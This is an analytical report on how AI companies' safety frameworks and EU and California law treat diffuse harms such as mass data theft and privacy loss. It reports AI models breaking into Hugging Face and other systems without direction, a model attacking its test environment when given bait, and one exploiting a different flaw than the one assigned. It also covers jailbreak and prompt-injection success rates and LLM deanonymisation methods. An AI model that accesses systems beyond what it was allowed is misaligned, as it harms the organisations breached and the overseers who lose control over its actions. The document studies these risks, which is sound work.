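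The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can disagree with a company's judgement, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act. Signatories agree to interpret the Code's list of risks in good faith and to keep a record of their key decisions for the office. A signatory would be breaking its commitment if it never considered privacy, but probably not if it considered privacy and rejected it for a documented reason.

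A company that did find the risk systemic would have to write scenarios for it, estimate its probability and severity, and set criteria for how much of it is acceptable. None of the four large developers' voluntary frameworks does this for privacy. The harm would not need to be sudden, because the Code lists speed and irreversibility as only two of six "contributing" characteristics. Another is that the risk grows with a model's reach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable.

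The third draft of the Code made it optional for companies to consider risks to fundamental rights. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups and researchers, objected that companies could then choose which risks to investigate. The letter denied that systemic risks must emerge from high-impact capabilities, and pointed out that the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact. It added that systemic risks are significant because of their reach or effects, and need not be narrowed further by severity.

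The experts who chaired the drafting, by contrast, urged the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

The final Code requires companies to consider privacy and discrimination when they compile their lists of risks, but a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic. The chairs seem to have the better reading of that requirement, since it is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, while the passage about equivalent impact concerns which models the Act covers. But the letter's signatories are right about severity, because the definition doesn't require a harm to be catastrophic.

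The Code's incident-reporting rules cover smaller harms. A signatory has 10 days to report even a single death involving its model, and 15 days to report an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It must also take such incidents into account when it assesses systemic risk. A long series of reported privacy violations could make it hard for a company to keep leaving privacy out of that assessment, even if each violation affected few people.

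The AI Office has had little time to test how companies apply these rules. Its full powers of investigation and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed some of its deadlines, but the systemic-risk obligations stayed on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. From 2 December, the amendments also ban AI systems designed to make realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, whether or not a company considers the risk systemic.

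### How OpenAI combined the definitions

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has to satisfy both California and EU law. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for the risks that either law covers. It defines the term as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The definition doesn't mention serious injuries, which California's law counts. But because OpenAI gives the figures only as an example of severe harm, the definition could also cover harm that does not come from a single incident.

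OpenAI addresses only the Code's four named risks, which do not include privacy or discrimination. It does not say whether it considered those two. It may have done so in the fuller framework that signatories give to the AI Office, since this document is only the public summary.

Fraud could fall under two of the four risks. OpenAI's description of loss of control includes conduct without human direction that would be theft or extortion if a human did it, an item taken from California's list. But the tiers for this risk measure how independently a model works and how well it evades detection, not how much it could steal or from how many people.

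Fraud could also count as harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes this risk more narrowly than the Code does. The Code covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations, which would include a model that runs romance scams on thousands of people. OpenAI's examples would not cover such scams, because they are limited to influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

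About a year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, it returned to the subject in one of its frameworks, apparently because the EU's Code requires it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no tiers or capability threshold for it, though it has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand, which is reasonable because the harm depends on how many people a model's users reach. But OpenAI has not set a level of manipulation, measured by such monitoring, at which it would restrict or withdraw a model.

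## How a data breach affecting millions measures up to each definition

In 2017 hackers copied the records of about 147 million people from Equifax, a US company that collects people's borrowing histories and sells reports on them to lenders. AI had no part in the breach, but it is a good test case because it was one event with a known number of victims and published costs. Would a similar theft, carried out with an AI model's help, be large enough and of the right kind to count under each definition?

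### What the breach cost Equifax

The Equifax breach doesn't seem to have required much skill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Equifax had received an alert in March 2017 about a critical flaw in one of its databases. According to the FTC, the security team ordered repairs within 48 hours, but nobody checked that the staff responsible had made them. Hackers entered through the flaw, found administrators' passwords in an unprotected file and moved around the network for months. They took 145.5 million Social Security numbers, which Americans use to identify themselves to banks and tax authorities, along with names, dates of birth and 209,000 payment card numbers.

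Equifax settled with federal and state authorities for at least $575 million, without admitting fault. That included $300 million for a fund to help the victims, $175 million for the states and $100 million in federal penalties. Equifax also agreed to add up to $125 million to the fund if it ran out, which would bring the total to as much as $700 million.

Equifax's own accounts show a larger cost of about $1.58 billion, or $10.74 per victim, after insurance payments. The total consists of $800.9 million in losses from lawsuits and investigations, recorded in 2019, and $777.5 million in related costs between 2017 and 2019. It overstates the damage in one respect, because it includes new computer systems and better security, some of which a careful company would have bought anyway. But it leaves out any losses that victims never recovered.

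### What the victims lost

The settlement provides up to $425 million for the people whose records the hackers took, according to the FTC, or $2.89 each. The parties agreed on that amount, and it may be very different from what the victims lost. The fund repays only costs "fairly traceable" to the breach. If several companies have leaked a person's Social Security number over the years and a criminal opens an account with it, the victim can rarely show which leak the criminal used.

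Victims who already had credit monitoring, a service that warns people of suspicious activity in their credit files, could ask for up to $125 in cash instead. So many people made claims that the administrators warned on the Equifax Data Breach Settlement website that these payments would probably be "substantially lowered". Compensation per person fell because more victims asked for it, whereas a good measure of harm would rise as more victims came forward.

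Losses from a breach are also very uneven. Most victims probably never noticed any effect, while a few may have spent months clearing a stranger's debts from their records. One person could claim up to $20,000 from the settlement, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. EPIC also cites a congressional report that counted more than 52,000 consumer complaints after Equifax announced the breach, or about one for every 2,800 victims. This is weak evidence of how many people suffered a loss, because some victims will not have known they could complain and others may have complained out of worry or anger.

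Losses can come long after a breach, because a stolen date of birth is as useful to a fraudster in ten years as it is today. Victims of the Equifax breach who discover misuse of their information can get free help restoring their identity until January 2029, more than eleven years after the company announced the breach, but the deadline for claiming money passed in January 2024. Someone whose information is first misused in 2027 will therefore get help but no money, and the loss may never appear in any total for the breach.

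Fear and exposure are even harder to price, because nobody buys or sells them. An economist could ask people how much they would pay to keep their medical history private, or how much they would want for letting a stranger read it. The same person might offer $50 to keep it private but refuse $10,000 to share it. With 150 million victims, the total would be $7.5 billion using the first question and more than $1.5 trillion using the second.

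American courts have been wary of compensating people for a loss that has not happened yet. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, 8,185 people sued another credit-reporting company because it had wrongly flagged them in its files as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages because TransUnion had sent the misleading reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not claim damages for the risk that TransUnion would send theirs. Victims of a breach fall between these two groups, because an outsider already has their records but may never use them.

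This caution makes sense in a court, which has to decide what a company owes to particular people, but less so in a safety framework, where the staff who write threat models already estimate future harm. Uncertainty about each victim matters less when there are many. If one victim in a thousand loses $20,000, 147 million victims will lose about $2.9 billion in total, even though nobody can say in advance which of them will lose money.

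### How much each victim would have to lose

Losses from a breach with 150 million victims would reach California's $1 billion if they averaged $6.67 per person. They would reach $200 billion, a low reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions", if they averaged $1,333. If each victim lost $100, it would take 10 million victims to reach $1 billion and 2 billion victims, more than the population of any country, to reach $200 billion.

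The table shows what the Equifax breach would have cost its 147 million victims under various assumptions. The $25 an hour for people's time and the shares of victims who lose $20,000 are invented.

| Assumption | Average per victim | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Victims lost what the settlement provides for them, at most | $2.89 | $425 million |
| Everyone lost two hours, worth $25 each | $50 | $7.4 billion |
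| Everyone lost the full $125 of the cash offer | $125 | $18.4 billion |
| One victim in 100 lost $20,000 | $200 | $29.4 billion |
| One victim in 14 lost $20,000 | $1,429 | $210 billion |

Only the last assumption puts the total above $200 billion, and it is hard to believe because banks, courts and newspapers would have noticed ten million people losing $20,000 each. Seventeen minutes of each victim's time, at the same hourly rate, would be enough to pass $1 billion. Nobody knows the true total, but it was probably above California's $1 billion, if every kind of loss counts, and far below OpenAI's $200 billion. The two figures differ by a factor of 200, which leaves a lot of room for error in the estimates.

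A breach could more easily qualify as severe through injury than through financial loss. OpenAI's definition also covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and if a breach affects 150 million people, 2,000 is only one in 75,000 of them. A theft of credit files is unlikely to lead to even that many deaths or grave injuries, but a theft of psychiatric notes, or of the addresses of people hiding from violent former partners, might. However, a few thousand suicides and assaults spread over several years would be difficult to trace to a breach.

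### OpenAI's five criteria

The Preparedness Framework gives a risk its own threshold only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI applies these criteria to risks from a capability rather than to single events, so the relevant risk here is that a model will help someone repeat the Equifax breach.

A model could plausibly help with the theft. OpenAI judges that its Astra model, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, and that nobody has to direct it at every stage. The Equifax hackers used a flaw that the company already knew about. Models have also broken into real organisations by accident. Besides the intrusion at Hugging Face, Constantin mentions three Claude models that gained unauthorised access during tests Anthropic had set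 up wrongly. But OpenAI requires a plausible path to *severe* harm, and after the theft somebody must still use the records to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or badly hurt thousands of people.

OpenAI could measure part of the risk by building a copy of a badly maintained network and testing whether a model can break in and take the records. But OpenAI wants to test capabilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm, and skill at intrusion would track it only loosely. The same skill might yield ten thousand records from a chain of dentists or 147 million from a credit bureau, and the harm also depends on who gets the records and what they want them for.

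By the arithmetic above, a repeat of the Equifax breach fails most clearly on severity. A different breach could meet that criterion if it led to injuries, or if criminals emptied the victims' accounts instead of only copying their details.

It is less clear whether the risk is net new. Hackers took these records in 2017, and OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline, so the theft of 147 million people's records from one company is not new in itself. But OpenAI also considers the scale, the cost and who is responsible. In February 2020, the US Justice Department announced charges against four members of China's military over the Equifax breach. If a model enabled a teenager to do what had apparently taken a military team, the outcome would be new in the relevant sense. Whether the same theft counts as net new can therefore depend on how the staff who write the threat model describe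 the thief.

The fact that large breaches have happened before should not exclude them from a capability threshold. OpenAI reserves its Critical thresholds for dangers with "no ready precedent", but it defines High thresholds as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". A model that made very large breaches ten times as common would fit the High definition quite well, if the breaches counted as severe harm.

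The criteria for plausibility and novelty are also in tension. Equifax's alleged carelessness makes it easy to believe that a model could repeat the breach, but it also shows that people could do it without one. A theft from a company with excellent security would be more clearly new, but until recently it would have been harder to present as plausible. Models like Astra reduce this tension because they make break-ins at well-protected companies plausible too.

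Whether the harm is irremediable depends on what data the thieves take. A bank can cancel a payment card in minutes. A Social Security number is much harder to replace, but lenders could stop treating it as proof of identity, and victims can freeze their credit files to keep others from opening accounts in their names. These remedies are tedious but feasible. No such remedy exists for a diagnosis, a genetic test or a fingerprint, because the victim cannot change it and nobody can recall every copy.

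OpenAI might object that the severe harm must be beyond remedy, not the exposure. Police can still arrest a blackmailer after medical records have leaked. That is a fair reading, but it fits financial harm better than loss of privacy, where a large part of the harm is that other people know. A theft of health records from most of a country could meet this criterion, and probably the first as well. To reach the required scale, though, it would still have to cause thousands of grave injuries, or the lost privacy would have to be given a very high monetary value.

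### The other definitions

The Equifax breach fits California's definition better in one respect, because it was a single incident in the ordinary sense. The FTC mentions multiple hackers, who had access from mid-May to late July, but they used one flaw in one company's systems. Frauds that other criminals committed years later with the stolen records might also "arise from" that incident, though a lawyer would have to prove the connection for each.

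California counts only damage to property or loss of it. Equifax's $1.58 billion consists largely of settlements, penalties, lawyers' fees and new computer systems. The hackers did not take this money, and a court might not call a penalty or a software upgrade a loss of property. Victims' wasted hours fit the definition even less well. If a court counted only money that criminals stole using the records, the breach might fall well short of $1 billion.

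OpenAI's document on complying with the law words this test slightly differently, as $1 billion of "property damages or losses". A generous reader could take "losses" to include legal bills and victims' time. The difference in wording is probably accidental, and OpenAI would still have to meet the law's version.

The law's definition also depends on human oversight. An AI agent's theft of the 147 million records could count if the agent acted alone, but not if a criminal approved each of its steps, although the victims would be equally exposed. The incidents at Hugging Face and Anthropic suggest that an unsupervised theft is no longer far-fetched.

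European law has no billion-dollar threshold, and a data theft affecting 147 million Europeans would very likely be large enough to qualify. A developer could still argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, since an older model could probably exploit a flaw that the victim already knew about. This argument weakens as the target's defences improve.

Google's framework is harder to apply, because Google puts no number on "severe". Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an Equifax-sized breach from 5 to 15 per cent, and such a breach costs its victims $18.4 billion, as in the third row of the table. The model then adds $1.84 billion a year in expected harm. Google's staff could call that severe or not severe without contradicting the framework.

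Meta's 2025 list of catastrophic outcomes included a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company. Equifax kept administrators' passwords in plain text, so it was not well defended, and a repeat of its breach would not match the description. It was sensible for Meta to specify good defences, because a model that can beat them is more dangerous, but the quality of a company's defences is a poor guide to how many people's records it holds.

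### When stolen files become a security catastrophe

Applying Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk means judging, without any calculation, whether a harm belongs with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The Equifax breach does not, because lenders kept lending and even Equifax survived without much trouble. The company lost $399 million in 2019, mainly because of the legal settlements, but its revenue rose 3 per cent that year.

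A much smaller breach could come closer. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. The records included many of the long forms on which applicants for security clearances describe their relatives, foreign friends, debts, drug use and psychiatric treatment. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. The breach had about a seventh as many victims as Equifax's, and most of them may never lose money. The government offered them credit monitoring, which doesn't protect them from a foreign intelligence service.

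The harm from stolen personnel files depends on who has them and what the state can no longer do as a result, so neither the number of victims nor the price of a stolen identity measures it well. A spy's fingerprints are of little use to a swindler, but a rival government could compare them with prints taken at its borders and identify officers who travel under false names. It could also look for officials with gambling debts or secret illnesses and try to recruit them. If a breach exposes a generation of experienced officers, the state cannot quickly replace them.

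Even so, great powers normally lose some spies, and the United States kept its alliances and a working government after 2015. To count as catastrophic in Anthropic's sense, a breach would probably have to disable something that other countries also depend on. For example, a rival might use stolen files to blackmail or locate the people who operate nuclear forces during a crisis, when their government could not tell whom to trust. The harm would then come from the resulting war or failure of deterrence, so it would no longer be diffuse, even though the theft affected millions of people.

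Breaches can also be more dangerous together than alone. A government that had both the Equifax records and the personnel files could match officials who hold security clearances with their relatives' Social Security numbers and addresses. If the Equifax thieves were soldiers, as US authorities allege, their aim may have been closer to this than to consumer fraud. That would help explain why so many victims noticed nothing. A settlement that compensates people for fraudulent accounts and lost time would miss most of this harm, because it falls on the country rather than on any of the 147 million victims.

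## Whether cyberattack thresholds also guard against mass data theft

The data thefts at Equifax and the Office of Personnel Management both began with a network break-in. Most large AI companies have a capability threshold for help with such break-ins, so their safeguards may stop data thieves even though none has a threshold for data theft itself. This overlap is the best evidence against the view that the companies undercount diffuse harm.

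### When many ordinary attacks add up

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, such as a shortage of skilled hackers. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defences, or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI worries that such a model could favour attackers over defenders by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks".

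That is a diffuse harm. OpenAI accepts that many separate cyberattacks can add up to severe harm, as it does for terrorist attacks. It has acted on this view. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it has strengthened its safeguards against hackers with each launch since.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. The danger is that one person could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. The criteria don't include the volume of attacks, so a model that tripled the number of ordinary data thefts would remain at High however many records the thieves took. OpenAI would need safeguards before releasing it, but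 would not have to halt its development.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document about its legal duties, has three tiers for cyberattacks. Tier 1, the lowest, covers models that are no more useful than public sources, or that give material help with known methods of attack. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 is "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". Data thefts from fifty clinics could therefore belong in Tier 1 if the thieves used known methods, and in Tier 2 if the model had automated the whole campaign.

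### The other companies' thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Meta and Anthropic have since replaced the framework versions listed here.

| Company and level | What the model can do | Would mass data theft fit? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Yes, including many small thefts |
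| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human guidance | Only thefts from well-defended organisations |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Perhaps a very large breach |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically | Yes, if the victim is well protected |
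| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and exploit critical flaws in popular, secure software before defenders can fix them | Yes, as one possible result |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Enable widespread economic damage through fraud and scams | Not the theft, but perhaps later fraud |
| Microsoft, Medium | Help low-skilled people with low-level phishing and similar deception | Some small thefts |
| Microsoft, High | Help people of low to medium skill with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Only if copying records counts as destructive or disruptive |
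| Microsoft, Critical | Help low-skilled people exploit major flaws, or experts attack hardened targets in new ways | Yes, as one possible result |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their use | Yes, as one possible result |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | Enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Yes, if "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" include copying records |

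Meta's third level explicitly covered diffuse harm. It concerned financial losses rather than stolen records, but it shows that a company can set a threshold for losses spread over many people alongside its thresholds for sophisticated hacking.

Like Google's other levels, its level for cyberattacks leaves it unclear whether many small harms can add up to a severe one. It also mentions only "high impact" attacks. A thousand thefts of 147,000 records each would expose as many people as the Equifax breach, yet none would clearly count as "high impact".

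The Forum distinguishes help that lets one attacker carry out an enormous attack from "cumulative" help, which creates many novice attackers who may together overwhelm defenders. It doesn't say how companies should define cumulative help. OpenAI's High threshold partly addresses this, since the stated danger is a larger volume of attacks, but OpenAI has not said how large an increase would be too much.

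The Forum treats data theft as a possible catastrophe. It advises companies to start with the worst outcomes they can identify, and one of its examples is "significant economic damage from data breaches". However, the historical disasters it suggests studying are the Morris worm of 1988 and NotPetya of 2017, malicious programs that spread between computers and disrupted them. A company that based its threat models on those two would learn little about data theft.

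This may matter less for testing than one would expect. In a common type of test, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a "flag", usually a hidden piece of text that proves it got in. Retrieving a flag is much like copying a patient's file, so these tests should measure a data thief's skill fairly well. They are worse at showing how often thieves would succeed, partly because even realistic practice networks may have no defenders, as the Forum points out.

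### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI also disclosed that month that it had stopped some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

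Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls during the pause, and OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The evidence for the rating came from tests of how well Astra finds and exploits flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of them in training, and in one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. When experts had Astra attack a well-defended browser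 and operating system, it produced working attacks on both.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Its goal was to prevent criminals from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in "hardened critical systems" or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. That goal does not cover breaking into a poorly defended clinic. The same safeguards may well prevent such a break-in too, but OpenAI could meet its goal for the Critical threshold even if they did not.

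Refusals probably do the most to prevent data theft. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests even when users try to trick it into helping. In a test made up of such tricks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a thief can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice, attempts on the same request are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters that this test left out.

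OpenAI also watches accounts for signs of abuse. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI considers high-risk, and monitoring systems track those users' activity across several conversations. This could be useful against someone who steals data from one organisation after another, because the pattern may be more suspicious than any single request.

At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. The restriction makes it harder to use Astra to find new flaws, but it would do less to prevent a repeat of the Equifax theft, which relied on a known flaw.

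Some of OpenAI's monitoring looks explicitly for data theft, but by the model itself. OpenAI introduced this monitoring for training and testing after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it uses a similar system for Astra's users. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an internal alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. That might be too slow to prevent the theft of a database. At 500 bytes per person, the records of 147 million people take up about 74 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in ten minutes. The system for Astra's users is designed to stop suspicious activity automatically.

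OpenAI has also made Astra better at protecting personal data in ways that do not depend on its hacking threshold. An AI agent that reads someone's email may find a message with hidden instructions to send private files to a stranger. In OpenAI's tests of such attacks, called indirect prompt injections, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent, compared with 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, which made failures about 18 times rarer. At that rate, about 2,100 of every million equally difficult attacks would still succeed. Each success might expose only one person's files, a diffuse harm that no cyber threshold describes.

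OpenAI acknowledged that limiting access to Astra would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A hospital that cannot use the best model to find weaknesses in its own network may remain vulnerable to data theft for longer, so stricter safeguards could protect patients' records in some cases and endanger them in others.

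### Anthropic's restriction without a threshold

The cyber threshold that the Forum lists for Anthropic comes from an earlier version of the company's policy. In that version, Anthropic treated hacking as a capability that needed investigation and had not decided exactly what level would require stronger safeguards. Its current policy has no threshold for hacking.

Anthropic nevertheless restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In June,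 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

A company can hold a model back without having promised to, so Anthropic might still act on a model that was good at stealing personal data, even though its policy has no threshold for one. Anthropic took about two months to move from restricted access to a general release, whereas OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first warning. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI also kept Astra's most advanced abilities from most users, but it gives no evidence that having a threshold made OpenAI more cautious than Anthropic.

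A published threshold mainly helps people outside the company. OpenAI had described the Critical level sixteen months before Astra's release, so anyone could compare the test results with the description and ask whether the company was keeping its word. Anthropic's critics had no equivalent text for Mythos, so they could not have said in advance what would lead the company to restrict a model or lift the restriction.

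Relying on a company's discretion also works better for sudden dangers than for gradual ones. A model that breaks into systems its predecessors couldn't will alarm its testers. But a model that made data theft 10 per cent more common would produce no alarming test result, and competitors would be releasing similar models in the meantime. By August 2026 both companies were offering some models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping development, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

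### Evidence that AI adds to data theft

Criminals have already used AI models to steal personal data. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The thief threatened to publish the stolen data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The thief also used Claude to help choose which files to take and how much to demand.

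This is a small example of diffuse mass harm. Seventeen ransoms of $500,000 would total $8.5 million, far below any company's or legislature's figure for severe harm. Under a single-incident clause, each theft would probably count separately. The ransom is also a poor measure of what patients and parishioners lost.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. If human labour had been the only limit, the same team could have run five to ten times as many operations as without Claude. That limit is very close to the bottleneck in OpenAI's High threshold. But labour was probably not the only limit, since Claude sometimes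 claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

Neither report shows how much harm AI added. Without Claude, the spies might have broken into the same organisations more slowly, and the extortionist might have hired an accomplice or given up. Anthropic can also report only misuse it notices on its own service. Better detection would produce more reports even if thefts were falling, and a thief who used a freely downloadable model would not appear in them.

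In the best-documented AI break-in of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without a criminal directing them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company was testing the models with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident is weak evidence of how often models break into organisations in ordinary use, and OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented it.

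OpenAI later built a test from the incident that gave models a very hard task and bait to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging about accidents of the same kind, though OpenAI cautions that a lack of failures in testing does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere.

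Figures on software flaws provide broader but less direct evidence. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported by the technology site Clubic. VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies that the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

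Even that does not mean data theft doubled. A single flaw can expose anywhere from nobody's records to those of millions of people, and thieves who have a stolen password need no flaw at all. Many of the new discoveries came from people trying to fix software, so AI may have prevented some thefts. But attackers may still exploit flaws from 2026 in later years, at organisations that never installed the repairs.

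An experiment could measure part of the added harm. The Forum describes trials in which some people attempt a hacking task with an AI model and others attempt it with only search engines or similar tools. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps. But such a trial wouldn't measure how often people attempt thefts or how much damage each theft does. AI probably adds to data theft, but nobody can yet give a credible figure for how much.

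### Thefts outside the thresholds

Hacking thresholds incidentally protect small organisations with poor defences the least. Several companies' thresholds mention well-protected systems, which would not describe a dental practice with old software and one shared password. Yet small organisations together hold a great many records. Thieves who robbed 14,700 practices with 10,000 patients each could collect as many records as the Equifax hackers took. People could hardly do this by hand, but a moderately skilled model working automatically might.

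OpenAI's High threshold could cover such a model, because it lists automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets as only one example of removing a bottleneck. But safeguards on the newest models would not help much if an older or freely downloadable model could do the job. OpenAI describes insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as decades-old problems. Paying someone to maintain the dentist's computers might protect more patients than adding another filter to Astra.

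Insiders can steal data without hacking. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff abroad to copy customers' details. The theft affected nearly 70,000 people. Better hacking tools would have made no difference, since the staff already had access. AI could still make an insider more dangerous, for example by picking out the wealthiest customers from thousands of files. But a request to sort a customer list looks like ordinary office work, so a safeguard designed to detect hacking is unlikely to block it.

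A model could also make past breaches more harmful without causing a new one or being able to hack anything. A criminal with two old collections of stolen records might ask it to match the names, find people who live alone and draft a letter to each of them. Every step resembles legitimate work by a charity or marketing department. The people who copied Equifax's files in 2017 could exploit them this way without any of the help that a cyber threshold describes.

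## Loss of privacy without a breach

People can lose their privacy even if nobody steals a record. Suppose a nurse complains about her hospital for years on a public forum, under an invented name, and one day her manager works out who she is from details in the posts. Nobody has broken into anything, and every detail was already public. Privacy erosion of this kind takes at least three forms:

- deanonymisation, or finding the person behind an account or record that carries no name;
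- inference, or working out a sensitive fact, such as an illness, from facts that seem harmless;
- mass monitoring, or following what a great many people do, at so low a cost that the watcher need not choose among them.

Investigators could do all of this before language models existed, but it took them hours per person, so they needed a strong reason to pursue someone. This protected people they had no strong reason to pursue. A model that can read untidy text, search the web and judge whether two descriptions fit the same person saves investigators much of that time.

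### Finding the name behind an account

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could cheaply identify people from their online posts. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn pages showing their real names. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 of them correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

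A second experiment used several steps to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model extracted revealing details from the posts, a search program shortlisted similar profiles, and other models chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. With the confidence level set so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, the system found 45.1 per cent of the owners. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

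The older method does much better on tidy data than on ordinary writing. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on the Netflix problem again, using very few ratings. AI agents identified 79.2 per cent of the people and the older method 56.0 per cent. The largest change is therefore in ordinary writing, which few people could previously search for identities on any scale. People who write more are also easier to find. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, they found 3.1 per cent of those with one film in common between the two sets of posts, and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more.

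False matches become a bigger problem when most of the people sought are not in the collection at all. Precision, the share of matches that are right, is then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of people sought who are in the collection. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share whom it matches with the wrong person. F is the share of people sought who are not in the collection but whom it matches with someone. Suppose T is 50 per cent, M is 5 per cent and F is 1 per cent. Then 91 per cent of the matches are right if everyone sought is in the collection, but only 32 per cent are right if one person in 100 is. An attacker can respond by requiring more confidence before naming anyone. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one in 10,000 of the people sought were in the collection, their method would still find at least 9 per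 cent of those present at 90 per cent precision. One name in ten would belong to the wrong person, who might face an angry employer or the police over somebody else's posts.

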